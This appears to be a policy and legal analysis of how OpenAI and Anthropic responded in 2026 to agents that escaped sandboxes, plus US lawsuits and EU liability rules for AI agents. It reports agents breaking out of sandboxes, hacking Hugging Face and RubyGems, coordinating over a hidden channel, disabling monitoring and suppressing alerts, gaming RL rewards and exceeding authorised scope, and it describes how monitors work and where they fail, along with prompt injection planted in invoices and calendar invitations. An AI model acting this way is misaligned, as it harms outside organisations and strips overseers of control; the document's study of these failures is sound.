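Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. Developers build an environment for each kind of task, with the tools the model may use and a program that scores the result. RL makes agents more capable and also gives a model that isn't ready for release many chances to act.

| Company | What stopped | When | What is known about the restart |
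|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to the RL environments it uses for its main models | April, for about a month | Each repaired environment had to pass a new review |
| OpenAI | Frontier models in research clusters, where they could run code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the July intrusion | A limited service returned fairly quickly; many tasks involving the Astra model were still waiting on 18 August |
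| OpenAI | RL on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks in the summer | The pause had ended by 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | On hold on 18 August | It restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic | Cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | After the July incidents | Internal and outside tests were running again by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Several weeks in the summer | Most RL had resumed by 31 August, but some environments were still waiting for review or better monitoring |
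| OpenAI | Other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | Late September | OpenAI said it would wait until it was confident in additional safeguards |

The August entries for OpenAI come mainly from its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and the restart date comes from its September post *Path to Astra*. The company says the new security requirements caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no amount. It had delayed the research partly because of early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the most serious level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's main document on severe risks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was also rewriting that framework.

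Accounts of the September pause differ. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI traced it to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. Reuters doesn't mention in its November investigation whether the training had resumed.

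A pause slows a company down, but it doesn't necessarily move computing power to security. The company can use the processors reserved for a delayed training run for other research in the meantime. OpenAI's decision to move safety and alignment work into the new secure environments first is clearer evidence of its priorities, because those projects could resume before others.

Anthropic began its April freeze because it had been producing RL environments faster than it could check them, and some of them rewarded models for cheating. During the freeze it found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments then in use. In February it had discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model showed signs of gaming its rewards.

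To find out what such faults can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments where models had cheated or could have cheated. It then tested the model in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other simulated systems. Neither the original model nor several public Claude models behaved as badly. The faulty environments were more concentrated than in ordinary training, so the result doesn't show how much harm they cause there. But it suggests that checking training tasks can reduce the number of attacks a sandbox has to withstand.

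### Computing power for monitoring

OpenAI has published one figure for the computing power its new safeguards use. It estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. This figure is unrelated to the 20 per cent OpenAI promised for alignment research in 2023.

The monitoring starts with small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token. They pass anything suspicious to larger models, which examine the agent's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the concern is a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, who are supposed to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false.

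Before the intrusion, OpenAI monitored the work it considered most dangerous, but not every training run or evaluation in which a model used tools. By August, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations involving tools if the model was at least as capable as its Sol model. It required monitoring of Astra whenever that model used tools.

The 20 per cent figure applies only to the work that OpenAI monitors. If that work took up a tenth of the company's computing power, monitoring would add about 2 per cent to the total. OpenAI hasn't published what share of its computing power the monitored work uses, and it says the computing power needed for monitoring varies substantially between tasks. Anthropic's conversation classifiers need far less computing power, but they don't analyse an agent's actions over many hours.

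Business Today reports that OpenAI replayed a recording of the Hugging Face incident with its new monitoring system switched on. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they entered Hugging Face's systems. This is encouraging, but OpenAI built the system after studying the incident and knew what the system should find. A better test came in September, when a model reached the live internet during training. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

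In the September incident, the model had already reached the internet when the alert arrived, which also shows a limit of monitoring. Anthropic uses a similar detector that blocks a suspicious action before it runs and then ends the task. This can prevent the first harmful step, but it depends on a model's judgement, and a false alarm stops legitimate work. Both companies also strengthened their sandboxes, which would still restrict an agent that the detectors missed.

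### A shelved release and higher rewards

At the end of September, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) also attributes the decision to poor results in safety evaluations. This is the most visible commercial sacrifice either company made, because OpenAI withheld a finished product it could have sold. Nobody outside the company knows how much revenue it lost, and an earlier version of Astra remained on sale.

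OpenAI also raised the rewards it pays outsiders for finding security flaws. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement that rewards for critical findings would more than quadruple, with up to $172,000 for exceptional ones. According to Volný, OpenAI pays up to $30,000 for an ordinary critical flaw in ChatGPT or Codex and up to $100,000, before bonuses, for an exceptional one.

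These amounts are small for a company of OpenAI's size. A hundred rewards at the maximum would cost $17.2 million, about what Microsoft reported paying to encourage people to disclose flaws. Higher rewards may be worth far more than they cost if they persuade a skilled researcher to report a serious flaw instead of selling it. But OpenAI's security staff must check the reports, and OpenClaw's maintainers found that this can take more time than the reports are worth.

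OpenAI announced the higher rewards in early November, along with a second period of intensive security work. It said it would bring in Cathedral Systems, a security start-up, to attack its systems using OpenAI's own models. Cathedral had said in late October that it had hacked into Anthropic and accessed internal chat channels. OpenAI made its announcement after Reuters asked it to comment on the staff warnings, so the timing may partly reflect the coming article. In *The Defender’s Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argues that old, neglected code hides significant flaws at every company and that defenders must find them before attackers do.

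### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

While OpenAI was moving engineers to security, it was also changing who assessed the dangers of its models. The Financial Times reported in August that at the end of July the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which had assessed whether models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the report, then added a denial from an OpenAI spokesperson, who said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team."

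The two sides agree on much of what happened. Senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects, such as biological risks and hacking. OpenAI says these leaders all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Nobody appears to have lost a job in the change. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether this arrangement still counts as a team. For security, it matters more whether someone can compare risks across subjects and stop a model's release or training. A specialist who works beside the engineers may notice problems sooner than a separate team. But if different specialists cover the model and its sandbox, both could miss a hacking risk that depends on the two together. Jain could prevent this if she has the authority and enough staff, which OpenAI's statement doesn't establish.

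### Three dismissed safety researchers

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. OpenAI says an investigation found that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It denies dismissing them for raising safety concerns.

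The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company and say OpenAI never explained in writing what they had mishandled. Greenblatt also denies leaking any confidential information. Balesni says the company had authorised him to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Investigators found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages on Signal, a private messaging service. OpenAI says it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

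Wang says OpenAI told her it dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, and later opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself. If Wang's account is right, OpenAI failed to apply least privilege to an employee.

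These accounts don't show whether the three broke the rules. A company has to protect its designs, especially after staff have complained for years that the designs were too easy to steal. But the dismissals may discourage employees from talking to outside reviewers. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to do so, and he wants companies to write clear rules for such contacts.

Balesni and others proposed that AI companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. A model that does more of its reasoning internally might work better, but OpenAI's monitors would have less to examine. OpenAI's research leaders have said they agree that the industry, including OpenAI, should commit to keeping advanced models open to monitoring.

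Both companies have also given outsiders more access. Anthropic agreed to let METR's staff use its internal systems much as employees do, although it advises employees not to share some categories of information, such as the design of its models. OpenAI ran a trial in which researchers from METR and Redwood worked inside the company. METR said OpenAI had removed some of the findings METR could share.

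### Anthropic's weaker promise to pause

Anthropic had promised since 2023 to pause training if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It removed this unconditional promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety rules, in a version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

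The argument for the change is that stopping alone may only send a company's customers to less careful rivals. Anthropic now distinguishes between slowing its own work when safety requires it and slowing the whole field, which it says needs coordination between companies and governments. It supports having a lawful way to slow the field, one that others could verify.

The new condition removes the promise when a company is most likely to need it. Two companies in a close race have the strongest reasons to skip safeguards, but if both adopted Anthropic's rule, neither would have to stop, because neither has a significant lead. A lead is also hard for outsiders to check, because it depends partly on models that rivals haven't released.

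In place of the old promise, the policy relies more on published plans and risk reports. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets public goals for preventing the theft, sabotage and manipulation of its models, and says that many of them will need large efforts across the company. The April transfer was one such effort. Anthropic still paused some training and testing voluntarily after dropping the promise. But those pauses lasted weeks, and Anthropic kept selling its existing models throughout, so they don't show what it would do if safeguards required it to stop for a year while OpenAI continued.

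### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed publicly to sell shares on the stock market on 26 October 2026. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, or 55 per cent of its revenue. According to the Los Angeles Times, it spent $7.33 billion on computing in all of 2025, out of total operating expenses of $12.65 billion.

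These totals cover both training models and running them for customers. Press accounts of the filing give no separate figure for security, so how much went to it remains unknown. Part of the security cost would be difficult to separate anyway, because an engineer who rebuilds a computing cluster may make it both faster and harder to attack.

The filing did disclose that Anthropic delayed the initial training of a new, advanced model by more than a month to better protect it against theft. Here the company clearly put security ahead of capability, although it was protecting its own property. A stolen model could also harm other people, but Anthropic would have had a strong commercial reason to prevent theft even without that risk.

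Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, as thezvi notes, so lack of money probably didn't force it to take engineers away from its products. Engineers who already knew its systems were harder to get quickly than money, and money can't make up the time lost when training is delayed.

Safeguards against misuse can also reduce revenue. Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. That is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, based on revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half and $16.8 billion in the third quarter. Some of those customers may have broken rules unrelated to security. Anthropic earns money from such customers while it investigates them, so faster enforcement would reduce its sales.

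Anthropic told investors that it must release increasingly capable models to attract customers, and that stronger safeguards can delay those models. Mint's *Anthropic warns of ‘catastrophic threat to humanity’* quotes the company's warning that capabilities may advance faster than it can develop safety and security measures. Anthropic may also have too little time to evaluate and protect new models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies list many possible problems in IPO filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings aren't forecasts. Thezvi thinks Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety so that it would look like a normal company.

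Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 each on 18 November, and trading began the next day. At the offer price, the shares the company itself sold were worth about $79.4 billion before fees. The seven founders keep 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, so outside shareholders can't easily force them to cut or increase security spending.

OpenAI filed confidentially for its own share sale in June, but Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* reports that OpenAI doesn't plan to go public until 2027. Until it publishes a prospectus, investors have no comparable account of what its pauses and staff transfers cost.

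## The American lawsuits over OpenAI's agents

OpenAI hasn't published a prospectus, but lawsuits could force it to reveal how it weighed security against speed. Within seven weeks in autumn 2026, three plaintiffs asked American courts to restrain the company after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, and the state of California sued over the agents. Florida was already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users and cited the intrusion in requesting an emergency order.

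No ruling on any of the three requests is known as of December 2026, so the plaintiffs' accounts of OpenAI's conduct remain allegations.

| | LASST | Florida | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed | 29 September | Lawsuit on 1 June, request for an injunction on 28 September | 16 November |
| Main legal basis | Unfair competition, through the state's hacking law | Deceptive and unfair trade practices | Unfair competition and public nuisance |
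| Who was allegedly harmed | LASST, which diverted staff and money | Consumers in Florida, especially minors | The public, including businesses and institutions |
| Remedy sought | An order against unauthorised access, but no damages | No new models without outside approval, and limits on ChatGPT | Secure testing, penalties and surrender of profits |
| Latest known state | OpenAI contests the suit | Request pending in mid-November | Awaiting a first ruling in late November |

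### Unfair competition and public nuisance

California's Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains, and it isn't limited to disputes between rival companies. A practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law, so a plaintiff can use the statute to enforce a rule that the plaintiff couldn't enforce directly. To decide whether a practice is unfair, a court may weigh its harm against its usefulness. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if nobody intended to deceive.

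A public nuisance is conduct that unreasonably harms a whole community or a large number of people, such as running a factory whose smoke covers a town. California argues that unsafe testing qualifies because the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs its social value. But the known break-ins reached a limited number of organisations, and Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed only five customer datasets, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The nuisance claim therefore depends heavily on what later agents might do.

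### Applying a hacking law when nobody ordered the hack

LASST relies on California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. The law lets a computer's owner sue a hacker, but Hugging Face isn't a party to the case, so LASST argues that the hacking was an unlawful business practice. The group bases its right to sue on the staff time and money it had to divert to the incident (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI could reply that a group devoted to AI safety would have done this work anyway.

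The Act applies to someone who knowingly accesses a computer without permission. In an ordinary case, a person logs in to an account that he knows isn't his. No OpenAI employee is known to have told the agents to enter Hugging Face in July. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and Hugging Face's investigators believe that one of them inferred that the site might hold the solutions. That agent's behaviour looked deliberate, but software can't be a defendant, and the people who set the exercises may not have known what the agent was doing.

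To get around this problem, LASST alleges both that the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's computers and that OpenAI's staff or officers caused them to do so. According to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, LASST claims that these people acted "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Willful blindness means strongly suspecting something and deliberately avoiding confirmation. As evidence, LASST points out that OpenAI switched off the classifiers meant to stop dangerous hacking and gave its agents tasks that they couldn't solve as intended.

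That shows OpenAI knew the tests were risky, but not necessarily that it expected the agents to attack a real company. It had put them in a sandbox, which suggests it meant to contain them. LASST also cites a May attack by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems, a library of shared code. The public learned of this attack only after July. The claim of willful blindness becomes much stronger if OpenAI employees knew about it before the July test and still ran that test with the same weaknesses. If they missed the attack, they may have been careless, but they weren't deliberately avoiding the truth.

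The appeals court that allowed Perplexity's Comet agent back onto Amazon reasoned that Comet's users, not Perplexity, were accessing the site. In the July test, everyone who gave the agents their tasks worked for OpenAI. This makes it easier to attribute the access to OpenAI, although the Comet ruling concerned a different, federal law.

### What AB 316 changes

AB 316, a California law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025, prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own. OpenAI therefore can't defeat LASST's claim just by showing that the agents chose Hugging Face themselves.

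AB 316 doesn't make a developer automatically liable for everything its AI does. A plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the claim, and the developer can still argue that it didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it. If the hacking law requires someone at OpenAI to have known about the access, the plaintiff must still prove that knowledge. LASST's case may show how a court applies the two laws together.

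California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also accuses OpenAI of letting agents enter other organisations' systems, but he has easier ways to win. He could prove that its testing was unfair or a public nuisance, or that it misled people about its safeguards, without proving that an employee knew of a particular break-in. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) quotes his allegation that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", which anticipates a defence AB 316 still permits, that the harm was unforeseeable.

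### Florida's request for outside approval

Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT before the Hugging Face intrusion. In the June complaint, the state's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, alleged that OpenAI's misrepresentations and carelessness had aided mass shooters, encouraged suicides and addicted minors to the chatbot. The suit is based mainly on Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. It has ten counts, including negligence and public nuisance, and names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and five OpenAI companies as defendants, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

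In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court, as Dickerson (2026) reports in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. Uthmeier then asked for a temporary injunction, which would apply until the trial ends. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), the injunction would require OpenAI to stop developing new models without independent safeguards and approval, stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, and stop misrepresenting the product as safe and reliable.

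A plaintiff usually has to show that waiting for a trial would cause irreparable harm. Uthmeier argues that a state enforcing this law has to show only a substantial likelihood of winning, according to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026).

Even under that easier test, he has to connect the agents to his original claims. His motion cites the intrusions at Hugging Face and RubyGems, and attempts on the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. These incidents could help prove that OpenAI's statements about safety were misleading. But a judge could correct misleading statements by restricting OpenAI's marketing, without stopping it from training models that consumers in Florida don't use.

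Uthmeier also relies on Altman's calls for government action, writing that OpenAI's leaders "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". OpenAI replies that it wants policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". Court records showed in mid-November that the request was still pending, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

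### California's claim about OpenAI's culture

Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". He accuses OpenAI of testing increasingly powerful models despite evidence that its security couldn't contain them. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped before the attack. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, la California fa causa* also reports an allegation that the company broke its own internal rules.

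Bonta's account of the 20 September incident also raises questions about OpenAI's later improvements. OpenAI said a person began reviewing the monitoring alert within minutes, but California alleges the training run didn't stop automatically and continued for another two hours before reviewers intervened. Both accounts could be true if someone looked at the alert quickly but nobody stopped the run until later. In that case, faster detection did little to limit what the agent could do.

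The specific failures described in these allegations could have come from a culture that favoured speed, from poor coordination, or from inexperience with a new kind of risk. The staff complaints that Reuters reported support the first explanation, which is Bonta's. OpenAI's pauses and its transfer of engineers count somewhat against it, although they came after the intrusion. Internal records could help settle the question, for example if they show a manager rejecting a repair because it would delay a model. But California can win without proving anything about OpenAI's culture, because its legal claims concern what the company did.

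### More than 80 incidents

California alleges that OpenAI told state investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had made only 27 of these incidents public when the state sued. Bonta has called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but that figure covers every loss of control that OpenAI reported to the state, and many of these may not have involved a successful break-in.

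Outsiders can't turn the count into a failure rate without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran. They also can't use it to compare companies, because closer monitoring finds more incidents. Florida cites a much larger number, the tens of thousands of cases that OpenAI and its competitors were investigating in September. According to the National Law Review (2026), Uthmeier's description of these cases includes attempts to avoid monitoring as well as escapes from sandboxes, so his figure covers a broader range of behavior than the count.

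The gap between 80 and 27 matters more for California's claim that OpenAI misled the public. The company may have kept some incidents private because they were minor or it was still investigating them. If it left out serious ones while promising strict controls and constant oversight, the state has a stronger case.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI calls LASST's suit "completely without merit". In response to California's suit, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the state appeared to "single out OpenAI over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". He said the company's actions since July included publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

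Anthropic's models had also entered real organisations' systems during tests. That doesn't show that OpenAI's testing was reasonable, because a whole industry can take too few precautions. In September, Bonta said that his office was examining Anthropic too, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

OpenAI's later repairs can't show whether its earlier precautions were adequate, but they may help it avoid an injunction, because a judge has less reason to order changes that a company has already made. The September incident helps California argue for an injunction because it happened after OpenAI had tightened its security.

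### How each remedy would change allocation

California asks for a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, they would owe $400,000 in total, less than three of OpenAI's largest rewards for reporting security flaws. If it instead counted each of the about 17,600 agent actions that Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed, the total would be $88 million. The deception claim could lead to a far larger penalty. If the court found that a million people were misled and counted each as a violation, the total would be $5 billion.

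A fine of $5,000 per incident would give managers almost no reason to move engineers to security. Making OpenAI surrender profits could have a larger effect, but a court would first have to work out which profits came from unsafe testing. This would be difficult because the July agents ran mainly on a research model that OpenAI wasn't selling.

An injunction could more directly change how OpenAI allocates its resources. California wants the company to use secure testing environments and monitoring, and a court could punish it for disobeying an order to do so. At present OpenAI can cut the computing power it uses for monitoring if a competitor pulls ahead, but a court order could prevent that. The order would have to be specific, since the September agent was monitored and still had two more hours to act.

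LASST's proposed order would let OpenAI choose how to comply, whether by strengthening its sandboxes, restoring the classifiers or running fewer hacking tests. The order would forbid "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without permission. If another agent escaped unexpectedly, OpenAI could argue that it hadn't acted knowingly, and the parties would return to the same dispute. LASST also asks for a broader ban on unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public, which might cover careless testing.

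Outside approval would affect capability work most. If OpenAI couldn't develop a new model until an independent reviewer accepted its safeguards, every week spent repairing a sandbox would delay the model. Security engineers would have much more influence over the schedule, and product managers would have a reason to give them more staff. But the reported request doesn't specify the reviewer or the standard, which would determine how much protection the approval provides. Depending on how strict the reviewer is, the process might stop useful research or might approve documents without testing the safeguards.

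Florida's order would also leave OpenAI's competitors free to continue. A group of non-profits, including Public Citizen, has sued OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. An order against all five would reduce the risk that customers would move to a less careful company, although developers elsewhere could still benefit.

Courts and investigators can obtain internal records even if none of the three plaintiffs wins. Alabama's attorney general demanded documents from OpenAI in August, according to MLex's *OpenAI facing investigation by Alabama AG into AI-driven Hugging Face hack* (2026). California issued a subpoena before suing and complains that OpenAI's answer contained little beyond attacks that were already known. If the lawsuits continue, the plaintiffs can ask for messages, schedules and budgets, which might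 show who chose to disable the classifiers and whether security staff asked for resources they didn't get. Managers who expect a court to read such records have a reason to take warnings seriously, but they may also discourage employees from writing warnings down.

### Whether lawsuits discourage disclosure

All three plaintiffs use information that OpenAI published. LASST quotes the company's account of the July test, in which about 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel and about 700 joined the attack. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* (2026) notes that Florida cites OpenAI's security disclosures as grounds for its injunction. Bonta uses OpenAI's early October report that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A competitor's lawyers could reasonably conclude from these lawsuits that publishing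 less is legally safer.

Not disclosing incidents also has legal risks, however. California's deception claim is stronger because OpenAI disclosed only 27 incidents publicly. A victim may also reveal an attack first, as Hugging Face did when it reported the July intrusion on 16 July, five days before OpenAI's statement. A company therefore has good reason to disclose an attack that the victim will probably notice, but less reason to disclose an escape that did no visible damage outside its own systems. Such escapes may be the most useful warnings, because other developers could learn from them before anyone is harmed.

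OpenAI kept publishing after LASST and Florida filed their lawsuits. It released its report on disabled monitoring, and about a month later it published research suggesting that more capable models are harder to supervise. Bonta then used both publications against the company. Courts could reduce this disincentive to publish by lowering penalties for companies that disclose promptly and completely. Requiring every developer to report would go further, because a company couldn't lower its legal risk by being less open than its competitors.

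## Strict liability in the European Union, and insurance

The plaintiffs suing OpenAI in the United States rely mostly on older laws about hacking, nuisance and unfair business practices. The European Union has instead rewritten its law on defective products to include software. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a manufacturer is strictly liable for certain kinds of damage that its defective product causes, meaning it must pay even if it was careful. The directive should make it easier for consumers to claim compensation when an agent destroys their files, but it excludes stolen money, leaked data and almost all losses suffered by businesses.

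The directive applies to products that reach the European market after 8 December 2026. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed this date from 9 December, so the rules also cover products launched on 9 December.

### When an agent counts as defective

Software is a product under the directive whether it runs on the user's computer or on a company's servers. A company that develops an agent is its manufacturer, and so is a company that sells another firm's agent under its own name. The provider of the underlying model can also be liable if the model is a component that made the agent defective. An injured person can then claim full compensation from either company. In Tsoy's model of the supply chain, by contrast, accidents cost the provider nothing directly.

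A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts judge this by what the public at large can expect. They must consider the product's design, its foreseeable uses, its ability to learn after release and any cybersecurity requirements that affect safety.

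OpenAI told users of its Atlas browser that its safeguards wouldn't stop every attack, and Microsoft gave similar advice about its Windows agents. Such warnings don't protect a company from liability under the EU directive. Its recitals, the explanatory notes before the articles, state that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

It is less clear whether an agent is defective just because it is vulnerable to prompt injection. A manufacturer could argue that nobody can reasonably expect an agent to resist every planted instruction when no developer knows how to build one that does. A claimant would probably do better to argue that the agent lacked an ordinary limit, such as a confirmation before it deletes a folder. Evidence that a competitor's agent has this limit would help but wouldn't be enough, because a product isn't defective merely because a better one is on the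 market.

Manufacturers also have a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. A discoverable flaw does not qualify, even if nobody could repair it. Developers have known about prompt injection for years, so the defence looks weak for that problem in general, although a company might still use it if the harm came from a previously unknown kind of attack.

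### Missing updates and outside attackers

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after it released the product. It can't use this defence if the defect came from software under its control or from a lack of updates needed for safety. A product stays under the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. A company that runs an agent on its own servers can do this for as long as it offers the agent.

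Suppose a company launches an agent in January. In March, researchers publish a way to hide commands in calendar invitations. The company knows how to block the attack but hasn't done so by June, when one of these invitations makes the agent delete a user's files. The company can't defend itself by saying that nobody knew of the attack in January. The directive doesn't require companies to issue updates, but it can make them pay for the damage if they don't. A user who neglected to install an available update may receive less compensation or none.

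The attacker's part in the damage doesn't reduce what the manufacturer of a defective product owes the victim. This matters for prompt injection because a victim often can't identify the person who planted the text, let alone sue them.

### How claimants get evidence

A user whose files have vanished may not have the agent's logs and can't inspect its model. Once he has presented enough evidence to make his claim plausible, a court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate. The company may have to compile new documents. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees them. The disclosed evidence might include the results of attacks the company tried on the agent before release and messages about fixes it postponed.

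The court presumes that the agent was defective if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in normal use. If a claimant still faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or its link to the damage after disclosure, he has to show only that the defect or the link is likely. He doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. This should help claimants in cases involving agents, which can behave differently when someone repeats the same task. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

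The presumption about mandatory rules links the directive to the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU regulation on the cybersecurity of products with digital elements. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires manufacturers to design these products securely, handle vulnerabilities during a support period and report flaws that attackers are exploiting. The reporting duty was set to start on 11 September 2026, and most of the other duties on 11 December 2027. If an agent falls under the Act and breaks one of its requirements, a claimant may not have to prove that the agent was defective.

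### Deleted photographs and stolen money

Suppose Anna asks an agent to remove duplicate pictures from her laptop, and it deletes all 8,000 of her family's photographs. The directive covers the destruction of data not used for professional purposes, so she may have a claim. A court would probably presume a defect, because deleting every photograph looks like an obvious malfunction.

Anna can claim the cost of recovering the photographs. If she can restore them from a free backup, she may have no financial loss to claim. If nobody can restore them, national law determines how much they were worth and whether she receives anything for her distress. Even a successful claim could therefore bring her little money.

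Now suppose Anna's agent pays her bills, and an instruction planted in an invoice makes it send €4,000 to a fraudster. The agent may be just as defective, but this is a pure economic loss, meaning she lost money without any injury, damaged property or destroyed data. The directive covers financial losses only when they result from one of those harms, such as income lost because a defective product injured her. Anna may still be able to sue over the €4,000 under her contract or national negligence law, but without the directive's strict liability.

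| What the agent causes | Covered by the directive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of family photographs | Yes, if there is a loss that national law can compensate | The data was private |
| Loss of a photographer's work files | No | The data was for professional use |
| Damage to a laptop that its owner uses for both work and leisure | Yes | Only property used exclusively for work is excluded |
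| A payment to a fraudster | Generally no | It is a pure economic loss |
| A leak of colleagues' salaries | No | A leak doesn't destroy data, though data protection law may apply |
| Loss of a company's customer database | No | Companies can't claim |

The theft of the salary file therefore falls outside the directive, and a check on email recipients would save the seller almost nothing in liability under these rules.

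### Who can't claim, and which software is exempt

Only individuals can claim, so companies that buy agents for their own use cannot. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), software sold purely between businesses is largely outside the directive. But the injured person doesn't have to be the buyer. If a photo shop's agent deletes a customer's private pictures, the customer can claim from the agent's manufacturer.

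The directive also exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. The exemption doesn't apply if a supplier charges for the software, or takes users' personal data in return for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or ability to work with other programs. OpenClaw's volunteers would probably qualify, since contributing code to such a project doesn't count as putting a product on the market. But a company that builds OpenClaw into a commercial assistant can be liable for flaws in the volunteers' code, which gives it a reason to pay for security work on the project. Nvidia and Tencent have done so for other reasons.

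Agents that companies are still testing are also mostly outside the directive, because a manufacturer isn't liable for a product it hasn't put on the market or into service. Hugging Face couldn't have used these rules against OpenAI in any case, because companies can't claim under them.

### Contracts that leave losses with customers

Terms of service can't limit what a manufacturer owes an injured person under the directive, and national law can't cap the amount. Contracts can still decide who bears many losses the directive doesn't cover, especially lost money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan Chase, which warned in October that customers who give an agent their login details would bear the losses themselves.

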